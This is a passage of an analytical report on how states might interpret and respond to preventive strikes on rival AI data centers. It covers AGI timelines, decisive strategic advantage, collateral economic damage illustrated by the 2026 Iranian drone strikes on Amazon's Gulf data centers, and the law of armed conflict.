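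The main reason for doubt is that a shortage of compute may limit AI research. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, find that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large models. If better algorithms help only when run on more chips, a million AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting for hardware. In August 2025, experts asked by METR gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%. These estimates predate all the evidence above and may now be too low, but a target deciding how to respond to a strike would have little better information.

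### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. More recent arguments for the idea usually start from the feedback loop. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made AI development only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A rival six months behind would then lack progress that takes five years at today's pace.

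They think such a lead might last for years or indefinitely, even if the improvements weren't explosive. They distinguish two levels of success for a state that uses its lead to develop weapons. "Subnuclear dominance" would let the state subdue its rivals in most respects but leave their nuclear deterrents intact. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrents as well, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defense that works. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* similarly claims that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. On this view, a country can fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles without upsetting the military balance, but superintelligence would affect every military technology at once.

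A state might also become dominant without fighting. In the accelerating model, the striker's share of the two states' combined capability rises from 60% to 88% by month 11, without it taking anything from the target after the strike. Whole economies could follow the same pattern if better AI earned money that paid for more chips and the larger economy grew faster as a result. The research organization Forethought has studied whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world in this way. If all countries instead grew at the same steady rate, each country's share would stay the same.

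Delaney adds that the leader could use its advantage to protect its lead by interfering with its rivals' AI development. This is a particular worry after a strike, because the striker has just shown that it is willing to interfere.

### The case against

Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, part of a RAND project, argues that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps. He expects it to be strong in some fields and weak in others, and he doubts that it will have straightforward effects in biology or strategic decision-making, where causes interact and chance matters a lot. Even where AI helps, validating discoveries and manufacturing products may take years. There would therefore be no single moment when one state could impose its will on everyone else.

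The point about small steps is weaker than it looks, because the accelerating curve has no threshold or sudden jump and still takes the ratio from 1.5 to 7 in 11 months. Mazarr's argument about unevenness and slow application is much better. If a new weapon takes three years to build, the target has three years to notice it, copy it or prepare a defense. The striker may still finish first, but it will struggle to do anything decisive before the target reacts.

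CNAS makes a related argument in its report on AGI. The state that builds AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence by using it to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. This would sometimes fail, and Cunningham and colleagues describe one way it could. AI might become superb at optimizing algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, but improve much less at messier practical work. The loop in which AI speeds up AI research would then accelerate, with little effect on the economy.

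Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that AGI would bring military advantages but thinks they are uncertain and easy to overstate, and that being first would bring smaller gains than people might expect. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself driving the race. They propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's progress by making its own AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter the rival's new weapons. If that could work for the United States, it could presumably also work for a target that has fallen behind because of a strike.

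A state that falls behind, or further behind, after a strike can also copy the leader, and ChinaTalk's figures suggest that following is easier than leading. But AI companies are getting better at preventing copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defenses have cut the data available for distillation by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. A target that has lost much of its compute might also struggle to use what it copied. Delaney raises this problem for China, which might remain uncompetitive even with the same models because it has fewer chips.

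Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest obstacle to a decisive advantage. Delaney points out that states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attempt to disable every missile would probably miss some. Dozens of warheads might survive, and even an attacker with very capable AI doesn't have a decisive advantage in any useful sense if it expects to lose several cities.

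This obstacle offers much less reassurance against subnuclear dominance. A government that can destroy its rival's cities may still lose its export markets and its influence abroad, and no one would expect it to start a nuclear war over semiconductor sales. But a target that expected to keep its independence would estimate a much smaller loss than one that expected conquest. In the earlier model of retaliation, the target held back if its loss was below 70.

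### What the target has to believe

A strike that leaves the striker ahead leads to dominance only if four more conditions hold. AI progress has to keep accelerating for long enough, the target has to be unable to catch up by copying, the striker has to turn its AI into power before the target can respond, and that power has to overcome or get around the target's nuclear weapons.

The earlier model left out these steps by assuming that an unresisted dominance-seeker would certainly succeed. If it might fail, and failure does the target no further harm, the same figures (43% suspicion, and losses of 100 and 30) make retaliation worthwhile only when the dominance-seeker's chance of success is above 70%. For four independent conditions to give that chance, each would need a probability of about 91%. Few people who have read the arguments on both sides would be that confident about even one of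 them.

The target would need much less confidence to justify a milder response. If the target lost only 10 by responding this way and the response worked equally well, it would be worthwhile once the chance of success passed 23%, or about 70% for each of the four conditions.

But the conditions aren't really independent. AI that improved extremely fast would be harder to copy in time and more likely to produce a way around a nuclear deterrent. A leader convinced of the first condition, the feedback loop, may therefore accept the others without much argument. This makes the feedback loop the most important point of disagreement, and the evidence on it comes largely from American companies that Chinese leaders have little reason to trust.

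Mazarr says that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. On that view, losing six months would do serious harm but would not be a lasting defeat.

An American strike might change Chinese leaders' minds. A government that thought progress was gradual would be unlikely to bomb a nuclear power's data centers to gain six months, so they would want to know what Washington had seen in its own laboratories. It might have seen signs that it was losing control of the technology, or it might have seen the feedback loop begin to accelerate and decided that six months would be enough to secure a lasting lead.

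## How beliefs about AI timelines change the value of a delay

A year's delay matters far more to a government that expects AGI in three years than to one that expects it in 30. Two governments with such different timelines could agree on how long a wrecked data center will take to repair and still disagree sharply about how much the target has lost. They would also disagree about why anyone would attack it and what would be fair compensation for a pause.

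### Four combinations of belief

Suppose each government expects AGI either soon (in three years) or late (in 30). Reaching AGI on schedule is worth 120 to the target, and stopping it is worth 120 to the striker. A one-year delay is worth 120 divided by the number of years left, so the striker gains 40 if AGI is three years away and 4 if it is 30 years away. The target loses the same amount, plus 5 in ordinary business while its data centers stand idle, for a total of 45 or 9. The striker also loses 25 by striking, mostly through the risk of retaliation. These numbers are illustrative, and their scale is unrelated to that of the earlier model of retaliation.

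A striker that expects AGI soon gains 15 by attacking. It would concede up to 25 in return for a voluntary pause, because beyond that it would do better by attacking.

| Striker expects AGI | Target expects AGI | Most the striker would pay for a year's pause | Least the target would accept | Possible settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | Late | 25 | 9 | The striker buys the pause |
| Soon | Soon | 25 | 45 | The target buys off the strike, or both pause |
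| Late | Soon | 4 | 45 | Both agree to leave AI facilities alone |
| Late | Late | 4 | 9 | No deal on AI needed |

If only the striker expects AGI soon, the two sides have plenty of room for a deal, at any price between 9 and 25. But if the striker strikes before they reach one, the target sees an attack that cost the striker 25 and, by the target's estimate, gained it 4. The target will look for a purpose that justifies the cost, and the obvious candidate is containment, an effort to keep the target's economy and armed forces weak in general.

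If both sides expect AGI soon, the target understands the striker's motive but still loses a third of the time it thought it had left. If it expects the striker to use that time to win the race, it stands to lose the whole 120. The striker can't buy a pause, because the year is worth as much to the target as to the striker, and the target would also lose business. The target could instead pay the striker not to attack. The striker gains only 15 by attacking and the target would lose 45, so the target could offer something in between, perhaps a share of what its AGI produces. It would have to keep that promise after AGI had made it much stronger. Alternatively, both could pause for a year. That would cost each of them 5 in lost business, and would be worthwhile if each valued an extra year of safety research at more than 5 and could check that the other had stopped.

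A state that expects AGI to arrive late would not strike data centers to delay it, but might strike them for other reasons. Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might attack the other's AI sector to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. A target that expected AGI within three years could easily mistake such an attack for a bid to win the AI race. The two states could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance not to attack AI facilities, and a state that saw little value in delay would give up less by signing.

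If neither side expects AGI soon, a strike meant only to slow AI progress makes no sense to either. A target that was struck anyway would be right to suspect that the attacker was trying to contain it.

Real governments assign probabilities to possible AGI dates instead of assuming one. A striker that gave each of the two dates a 50% chance would value a year's delay at 22 and would not attack. It would attack only if it thought the chance that AGI is near was above about 58%.

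### An offer can raise the price

In the most promising row of the table, only the striker expects AGI soon, but its offer may change the target's estimate. A farmer offered three times a field's value as farmland will wonder whether there is oil under it. Similarly, a target that values a year's pause at 9 and is offered 25 by its rival has to ask what the rival knows. If the offer persuades the target that the chance of AGI within three years is above 44%, the target will want more than 25 and the deal will collapse.

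Even a price that both accept can turn out badly wrong. Suppose they settle on 17. If AGI then proves near, the target has sold a year that was worth 45 to it for only 17, and has a strong reason to resume work in secret. If AGI proves distant, the striker has overpaid by 13 and may stop paying. They could link the payments to some measure of AI progress, but they would first have to agree on which results show that AGI is near, which is roughly what they disagreed about to begin with.

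### Private information and honest disagreement

Governments may disagree about timelines because one has evidence the other lacks. This is private information, one of Fearon's two reasons why rational states fail to settle. They may also have the same evidence and judge it differently, which is honest disagreement. Talks can do much more to resolve differences caused by private information than honest disagreement.

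Suppose both governments initially think there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. The striker's laboratory then gets a result that had a 60% chance of appearing if AGI were near and a 10% chance if it weren't. The striker's estimate rises to 60%, and so would the target's if it could verify the result. But a striker that wants to excuse an attack has a strong incentive to invent such a result. If the target thinks that a striker without a genuine result would fabricate one 50% of the time, the reported result raises the target's estimate only from 20% to 27%.

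Verification would be hard. Vaynman and Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, point out that intrusive monitoring could expose proprietary algorithms, training data, and perhaps military weaknesses. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because he sees no obvious threshold for attacking. CNAS adds that the arrival of AGI may not be a distinct or observable event.

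The striker and the target can sincerely disagree about whether AGI is near even after sharing all their evidence. Suppose the striker initially puts the probability at 50% and the target puts it at 5%. Both then study the same genuine result, which is three times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. The striker moves to 75% and the target to 14%. Both are more worried than before, but the gap between them has grown from 45 percentage points to 61. The result would have to be 19 times as likely if AGI were near to bring the target up to 50%.

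Delaney expects China to track American AI development closely, because it has capable spies and American projects are unlikely to be secure enough to keep them out. If he is right, Chinese leaders will see much of the same evidence as American leaders, and any large difference between their timelines will mostly come from interpreting it differently. CNAS reports that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could correct a false rumor about a laboratory, but it would do much less to persuade an official who had seen the results and wasn't impressed by them.

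### How far the forecasts differ

Forecasters disagree almost as much as these imaginary governments. Contributors to Kreps and colleagues (2025) gave dates from 2027 to the mid-2030s. The forecasts published in 2026 cover a wider range. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has questions about two kinds of general AI, and the dates here come from its July 2026 question list. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), published its figures in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

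| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage | AI that can do most economically valuable computer-based tasks | By 2027 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Mueller | AI that beats humans at a broad range of complex tasks and improves itself | Not before the 2030s |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Vaynman and Volpe | Autonomous AI that matches humans at most economically valuable work | Early to mid-2030s |
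| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The institute's two dates are medians, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI had arrived.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working year requires eight doublings, which would take about three years at that rate. However, the rate may not hold, and completing year-long tasks is not the same as AGI.

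Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. An AI that was superb at AI research but mediocre at law would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard. But a government considering a strike because it feared the research feedback loop would care only about the AI's research ability, so an expert whose date is 2050 might still expect the dangerous moment to come much earlier. The institute also warned in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. A government could also expect the danger too early. "Weakly general" AI might add little to a country's power, so a government that treated 2028 as its deadline could go to war over the wrong milestone.

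In the pricing model, a strike is worthwhile only if AGI is less than 4.8 years away, which, counting from October 2026, means before about the middle of 2031. One of the two Metaculus dates falls before that cutoff and the other after it, so even a government that trusted Metaculus completely would have to decide which of the two questions to rely on.

### Neither country is of one mind

In a CNAS report, Stokes considers four interpretations of China's interest in AGI and concludes that the country's approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities, but the Chinese AI community does not treat it as a guiding aim the way Silicon Valley does, and may never do so.

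Delaney finds that influential people in China are more skeptical than those in the United States that large language models will scale up to superintelligence. He warns that if the skeptics are wrong and stay unconvinced, China could be left working on other designs. Discovering the mistake suddenly could destabilize the race, because leaders who had expected AGI in decades would now expect it in a year or two, when they were already behind and had little time to negotiate.

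An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, differs from both the racers and the skeptics. It argues that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but that some of the worst risks cross borders and no country can manage them alone. Its examples include cyber operations, biological research, autonomous weapons and disinformation, none of which requires AGI. A Chinese official who held this view could sympathize with the wish for more time without accepting any American timeline. But the article recommends dialogue, and its author would presumably expect a state that wants more time to try talking first.

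Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's open-source strategy and presented the country as a partner to others in a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. A government that expected one country to win a decisive monopoly within a few years might be less willing to let its companies give their models away. The strategy is weak evidence that China's government doesn't expect this, because a country that is behind also has good commercial reasons to give models away. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese model launched at the same time, admitted that it was not at the frontier.

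American opinion is just as divided. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a zero-sum narrative, common among American policymakers and think tanks, in which whoever reaches something like AGI wins. Frelinger and Mueller reject that view. In an interview for RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger worries that a contest about expectations creates many opportunities for misunderstanding and "self-induced fears".

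An attack would therefore be poor evidence of what a whole country believed. It might only show that people who expected AGI soon were winning the policy debate at the time. Chinese analysts would have to guess which Americans had prevailed, and analysts who thought AGI was far off could readily explain the attack as an attempt to contain China, since Washington already restricts exports of AI technology.

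### When expectations lead to an attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the fullest treatment of how such beliefs affect the risk of war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different preventive strategies would work, what a state would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes both war and extreme demands by a rival that has grown stronger.

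Three of these variables have rough counterparts in the pricing model: the 120 at stake, the length of the delay, and the striker's cost of 25. The inevitability of conflict affects the stake, because a government that expected its rival to use AGI mainly to sell better software would put it much lower than 120.

Burdette and Demelash find the danger greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Slow diffusion would reduce the danger, because a state that was behind would expect to have time to catch up. They think a state might gamble on an attack if it expected a permanent loss and believed force could prevent that loss without starting a general war.

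They analyzed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This judgment is based on scenarios, so it doesn't give a probability to use in a model. One reason it may be right is that a government trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast of AGI timelines, which its own officials will dispute, whereas a government that already has AGI has seen that it works.

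The finding is a problem for a striker that wants only delay. An attack to preserve a monopoly is a bid for dominance, so if such attacks are the more likely kind, the target has some reason to read any strike as a bid for dominance.

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019, gives a somewhat different picture. Players act as government leaders and company executives while AI advances. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the designers' finding that, in the game, governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. But players know from the start that advanced AI may well arrive before the game ends. The result therefore suggests what leaders might do once they were convinced that advanced AI may arrive soon, but it is very little evidence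 of how easily they would be convinced.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about preventive attacks on a competitor's AI ecosystem, whether to secure a lead or to stop the competitor from reaching AGI first. RAND designed the game to explore the conditions under which competitors would resort to such attacks, how beliefs about AI's trajectory and timeline affect their strategy and risk tolerance, and what stabilizes or destabilizes the competition. The overview presents its conclusions as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. They are not estimates of how often real governments would attack.

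### The trouble with persuading a rival

If the target of a strike expects AGI late, the striker's obvious remedy is to explain why it expects AGI soon. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a problem with this for people who work on AI policy. Most of them would say that leaders should understand how powerful AI may become, but if Burdette and Demelash are right, the leaders who do understand are the most likely to attack.

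A striker that explains why it wants to delay the target's AI program could give the target the same motive. In the valuation model, a target that expects AGI in 30 years values a one-year delay to the striker's program at 4, and would never accept a loss of 25 to cause one. Once the striker convinces it that AGI is three years away, the same delay is worth 40 to it.

Persuasion may not even prevent retaliation. In the earlier model, if the target thought a delay-seeker was twice as likely to strike as it had supposed, its suspicion was 27% and it held back. A state that sincerely expects AGI soon fits that description. But the target has also learned that AGI is close, so it may expect to lose more from being dominated. If that loss rises from 100 to above 110, retaliation is worthwhile again. And if the same news also makes a dominance-seeker twice as likely to strike, suspicion doesn't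 fall at all.

The striker could try to prove only that its leaders sincerely expect AGI soon, whether or not they are right. Records of internal deliberations, or expensive preparations that began long before the attack, might persuade a skeptical target that the striker was frightened and mistaken. The target could then attribute the strike to that fear rather than to a policy of containment, and would have no new reason to attack anyone. This would work best for a striker with a weak AI industry. If the country that leads in AI is frightened, its rivals will suspect that it has seen evidence they have not.

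Kreps and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether uncertainty is dangerous. Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI would encourage miscalculation, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable because rivals would form similar expectations. Vaynman and Volpe think that uncertainty about the size and durability of a lead discourages dramatic action. Both effects are plausible, but shared expectations are reassuring only if rivals can tolerate the outcome they expect. If two governments both expected the winner to take everything, each would have a strong reason to attack.

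For this reason, the physical state of the data centers matters as much as what anyone says about AGI. Burdette and Demelash recommend that states disperse and harden them and build spare capacity, so that AI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. If these measures cut the delay from a year to four months, a striker certain that AGI was three years away would value the delay at about 13. That is less than the 25 it would lose by attacking, so the attack would no longer be worthwhile. Mazarr thinks their size already protects the two largest programs well, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

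Mueller points out that hardening data centers also gives up some of the reassurance that their vulnerability provides to rivals. A government that announced AGI was near and then began fortifying its data centers would look very much like it was preparing to win. It would do better to disperse the data centers before the announcement, while the work could still pass for an ordinary precaution against power cuts.

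## Why hitting compute also hits the economy and the military

In the pricing model, the target loses 5 in ordinary business from a year of idle data centers, plus 4 or 40 from the delay to AGI. The 5 is only illustrative and may be far too low. Data centers that train AI models may also do work for banks, shops, ministries and armed forces, and bombing them would stop all of that work at once.

### What stops when a data center stops

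The attacker wants to stop training and the experiments that go with it. The target may lose less training progress than you would expect from the damage, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from the latest one if they have chips elsewhere.

The same site may also run finished models for customers. If it goes down, chatbots slow or fail, and so do the coding tools and AI agents that other companies rely on. The cloud servers that companies rent for their websites, payments and records can share the building and its power supply, though they often have nothing to do with AI.

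Governments rent cloud servers too. The Pentagon's main cloud program runs on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). The American military also runs Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence work.

The mix of work varies a lot from site to site. A campus built for one AI developer may do almost nothing except train and run models, while an ordinary cloud data center may do no advanced training.

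### The same chips can train and run models

Most leading AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, can both train AI models and run them. With common methods, training takes about 16 bytes of memory for each of the model's internal numbers, compared with about 2 bytes for running the model, before counting working memory. A large training run also needs thousands of chips on a very fast network, because they have to exchange results constantly. Running a copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips.

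A site built for training can switch to serving customers fairly easily. One built for serving customers may lack the network for a big training run but can still handle smaller experiments. A few chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, are designed only to run models, not to train them.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. The estimate covers only one company, and the split for a whole country would look very different.

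The distinction between training and running a model is also blurring. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Producing those attempts means running the model, so a chip can be running a model and training it at the same time.

### A strike aimed at 40% of a site's work

Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts (MW) of power: 40 MW for training, 35 for customer AI services, 20 for ordinary cloud computing, and 5 for government and military work. An attacker bombs the site only to stop the training, but the strike puts the whole site out of action for six months.

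If each megawatt does $1 million worth of work a month, the strike is meant to destroy $240 million worth of training but also destroys $360 million worth of other work. The target therefore loses $600 million, or 2.5 times what the striker intended. The real loss may be higher, because a bank's computing bill is much smaller than the business that depends on it. If every dollar of the other work supports $3 of business, the target loses $1.32 billion, or 5.5 times what the striker intended. The loss would be smaller if customers could quickly move to another data center.

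The target can also choose which work to give up. Suppose it has ten such sites, and moves AI chips from serving customers to training whenever it loses one. The table shows how many megawatts remain for each kind of work.

| Sites destroyed | Training | AI services for customers | Ordinary cloud and government work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 350 | 250 |
| 1 | 400 | 275 | 225 |
| 4 | 400 | 50 | 150 |
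| 5 | 375 | 0 | 125 |

Training doesn't fall until the striker has destroyed five of the ten sites, and then it falls by only 6%. By that point the target has no commercial AI services left and has lost half of its other computing. A government that considered AI research vital to its survival might well accept this, at least for a while. The strikes would then have done enormous economic harm while barely delaying AI progress.

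Real AI programs can't shift computing between uses so freely. If only one or two campuses have the network needed for the largest training runs, losing one would slow research however the target used its remaining computers. A cyberattack could, in principle, stop a training run without affecting the servers that banks use, although the target could still resume training elsewhere by taking computing capacity from its customers. But an attacker can't assume that a strike aimed at training will mainly damage training.

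### The attacks on Gulf data centers

The 2026 war with Iran shows how far the damage from hitting a data center can spread. The United States and Israel bombed Iran on 28 February, killing its supreme leader, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. On 1 March, drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS first reported falling "objects", then confirmed the drone strikes the next day in a statement quoted in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

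AWS divides each region into at least three zones, each with its own buildings and power, so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists disruptions at three major banks (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank), two payments firms and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company. AWS said the damage also affected government users, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

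Further attacks followed, though some rest only on the word of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC).

| Date in 2026 | Site | Confirmation | Iran's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | AWS, two sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain | AWS confirmed all three | The Bahrain site's role in supporting enemy forces |
| 1 April | AWS, Bahrain | Bahrain confirmed a fire at a company's site after an Iranian attack; AWS later reported that a second zone had failed in April | Retaliation for killings of Iranians, and the site's support for enemy forces |
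| Claimed on 2 April | Oracle, Dubai | None | Retaliation for killings of Iranians |
| July | AWS, Bahrain | None | Retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant |

Pattanaik (2026) reports the April fire in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. The ministry did not name the company, but a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's operations. The IRGC claimed both the Amazon and Oracle attacks in a statement reproduced in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026), but the UAE denied the attack on Oracle, according to a headline in Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai*. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reports that the IRGC claimed to have destroyed the site with cruise missiles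 in July. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain had commented, and W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports no confirmation on AWS's status page.

The damage lasted much longer than the first outage. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that on 15 September AWS said it couldn't restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the UAE zones. It had exhausted every option for recovering the data customers had left in Bahrain. Most customers had moved out after the March attack, before the second zone failed. This suggests that a striker could spare civilians a lot of harm by giving a few weeks' warning, but the target could use those weeks to move its training too.

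Any military effect is much less certain. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that AWS did not directly answer when asked whether the March strikes had affected American government or military work. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps sensitive and classified military work in the United States, although the damaged sites might have held some contractors' data. The attacker said it was hitting its enemy's military support, but the strikes disrupted several banks and had no confirmed effect on American forces.

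Iran's stated reasons changed from one attack to the next. Fars, an Iranian news agency, said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site in March to find out how such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. In April, the IRGC called the companies "espionage" firms, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). Gorman thought Iran mainly wanted to cause economic pain and put political pressure on Washington to stop its own strikes. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, it is highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites deliberately.

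Iran's attacks are good evidence of how far the damage spreads, but not of how a target would interpret a strike meant to slow AI development, because nobody has established that this was Iran's aim.

### If chips come to do the work of people

The target also has to consider what its chips would have done in later years. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a large number of capable AI agents would rival a skilled workforce, so buying chips would in effect buy labor. A country's power would then depend on how good its AI was and how many chips were available to run it. On this view, destroying a data center would be a bit like removing a city's workers.

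Suppose a chip does $10,000 worth of work this year, and better models double that figure every year. The chip would do $150,000 worth of work over four years, so if it were destroyed, a target that counted only this year's output would estimate the loss at a fifteenth of the full amount. If chips became so plentiful that the value of each one's work halved every year, the four-year total would be $18,750. The loss also depends on how soon the target can replace the chip.

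A striker that wants only delay probably expects the higher figure. It attacks because it thinks AI will soon be extremely powerful, which is also the main reason to think the chips will be extremely valuable. It can't easily tell the target both that superintelligence is close enough to justify bombing and that the target has lost only a few months of computing.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect economies to become so dependent on AI that switching it off would risk collapse. If they are right, the same strike would do far more harm in 2032 than in 2026. An attacker that wanted to limit the harm would therefore have a reason to strike early. But the evidence that AI was dangerous would be weakest then, and the target would be least likely to believe that fear was the motive.

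### Why enrichment plants are different

Hendrycks and colleagues compare sabotage of AI projects to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program. An enrichment plant also has civilian and military uses. Its centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to about 3–5% for most power reactors or around 90% for weapons.

Enriched uranium has much narrower civilian uses than compute. It fuels power stations and research reactors, some of which make medical isotopes, and does very little else. Even the link to electricity can be weak. Iran's only working nuclear power station, at Bushehr, has used fuel supplied by Russia, so stopping Iran's own centrifuges did not cut off electricity or prevent banks from processing payments.

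A state that sabotages uranium enrichment can say fairly plausibly that it objects to the bomb and not to the rest of the economy, though the target may still suspect a wider aim, as Iran often has. A state that bombs a large data center would find it much harder to convince the target that it only wants to slow AI, because the damage would also suit a rival that simply wanted the target to be poorer and weaker.

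Damage to the target's economy is an added benefit for many dominance-seekers but a drawback for most delay-seekers, particularly those that trade with the target. If it raises a dominance-seeker's chance of striking from 60% to 75% in the two-striker model and lowers a delay-seeker's from 20% to 15%, the probability the target assigns to the striker seeking dominance after a strike is 56% instead of 43%.

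### What the law of armed conflict says

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. A peacetime strike on a rival's AI program would not be a response to an armed attack, so it would be very hard to justify. A separate body of law covers how states may fight once a conflict has begun, regardless of which side was in the right.

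Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) allows an attack on an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Any other object is civilian, and the attacker must not attack it. China has joined the Protocol. The United States has not, but it accepts a similar test and interprets it more broadly, to include things that sustain an enemy's war effort.

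The Protocol has no separate category for objects with both civilian and military uses. A data center that passes the test is a military objective even if most of its customers are civilians. The attacker must still take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians and call off an attack if the expected harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the harm from a data center attack counts. Deaths that an attacker could foresee, such as those at a hospital that lost its records, are much easier to include than lost sales or a week without online banking. States also disagree about whether a cyberattack that disables a computer without damaging it is an "attack" under these rules.

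These rules create a problem for a state that strikes only to slow AI. It is worried about what a model might do in a few years, but the law requires a definite advantage, and a civilian model that might one day help to design weapons is a weak case. The state would do better to argue, much as Iran did, that the target's armed forces already use the site. But it would then be telling the target that it wanted to weaken those forces, which would undermine its claim that it wanted only to slow AI.

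### Remote sites and separate sites

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with many missile silos. This would save lives if an attacker bombed them. It would protect the economy much less, because a bank that relies on a data center in the desert still loses service when the data center goes down.

AI data centers can be fairly far from their users. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back, which hardly matters to someone waiting several seconds for an answer. This delay matters more for databases that keep identical copies in several places. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that this is partly why AWS keeps the zones in each region within 100 kilometers of one another. Training and many AI services could therefore move to remote places, while much of the ordinary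 cloud stayed near cities. The developer would still have to pay for power lines and fiber, and persuade staff to live there.

To reduce the economic damage, the target would have to separate its most advanced training from everyday services. This would cost money mainly because some chips would sit idle. Suppose a company has 100 chips and its customers need 60 by day but only 30 at night. If it uses the spare chips for training, training gets 40 by day and 70 at night, or 55 on average. If it permanently assigns 60 chips to customers and 40 to training, training gets only 40. To get back to 55, it would have to buy 15% more chips, which would add $1.5 billion to a project with $10 billion worth of chips.

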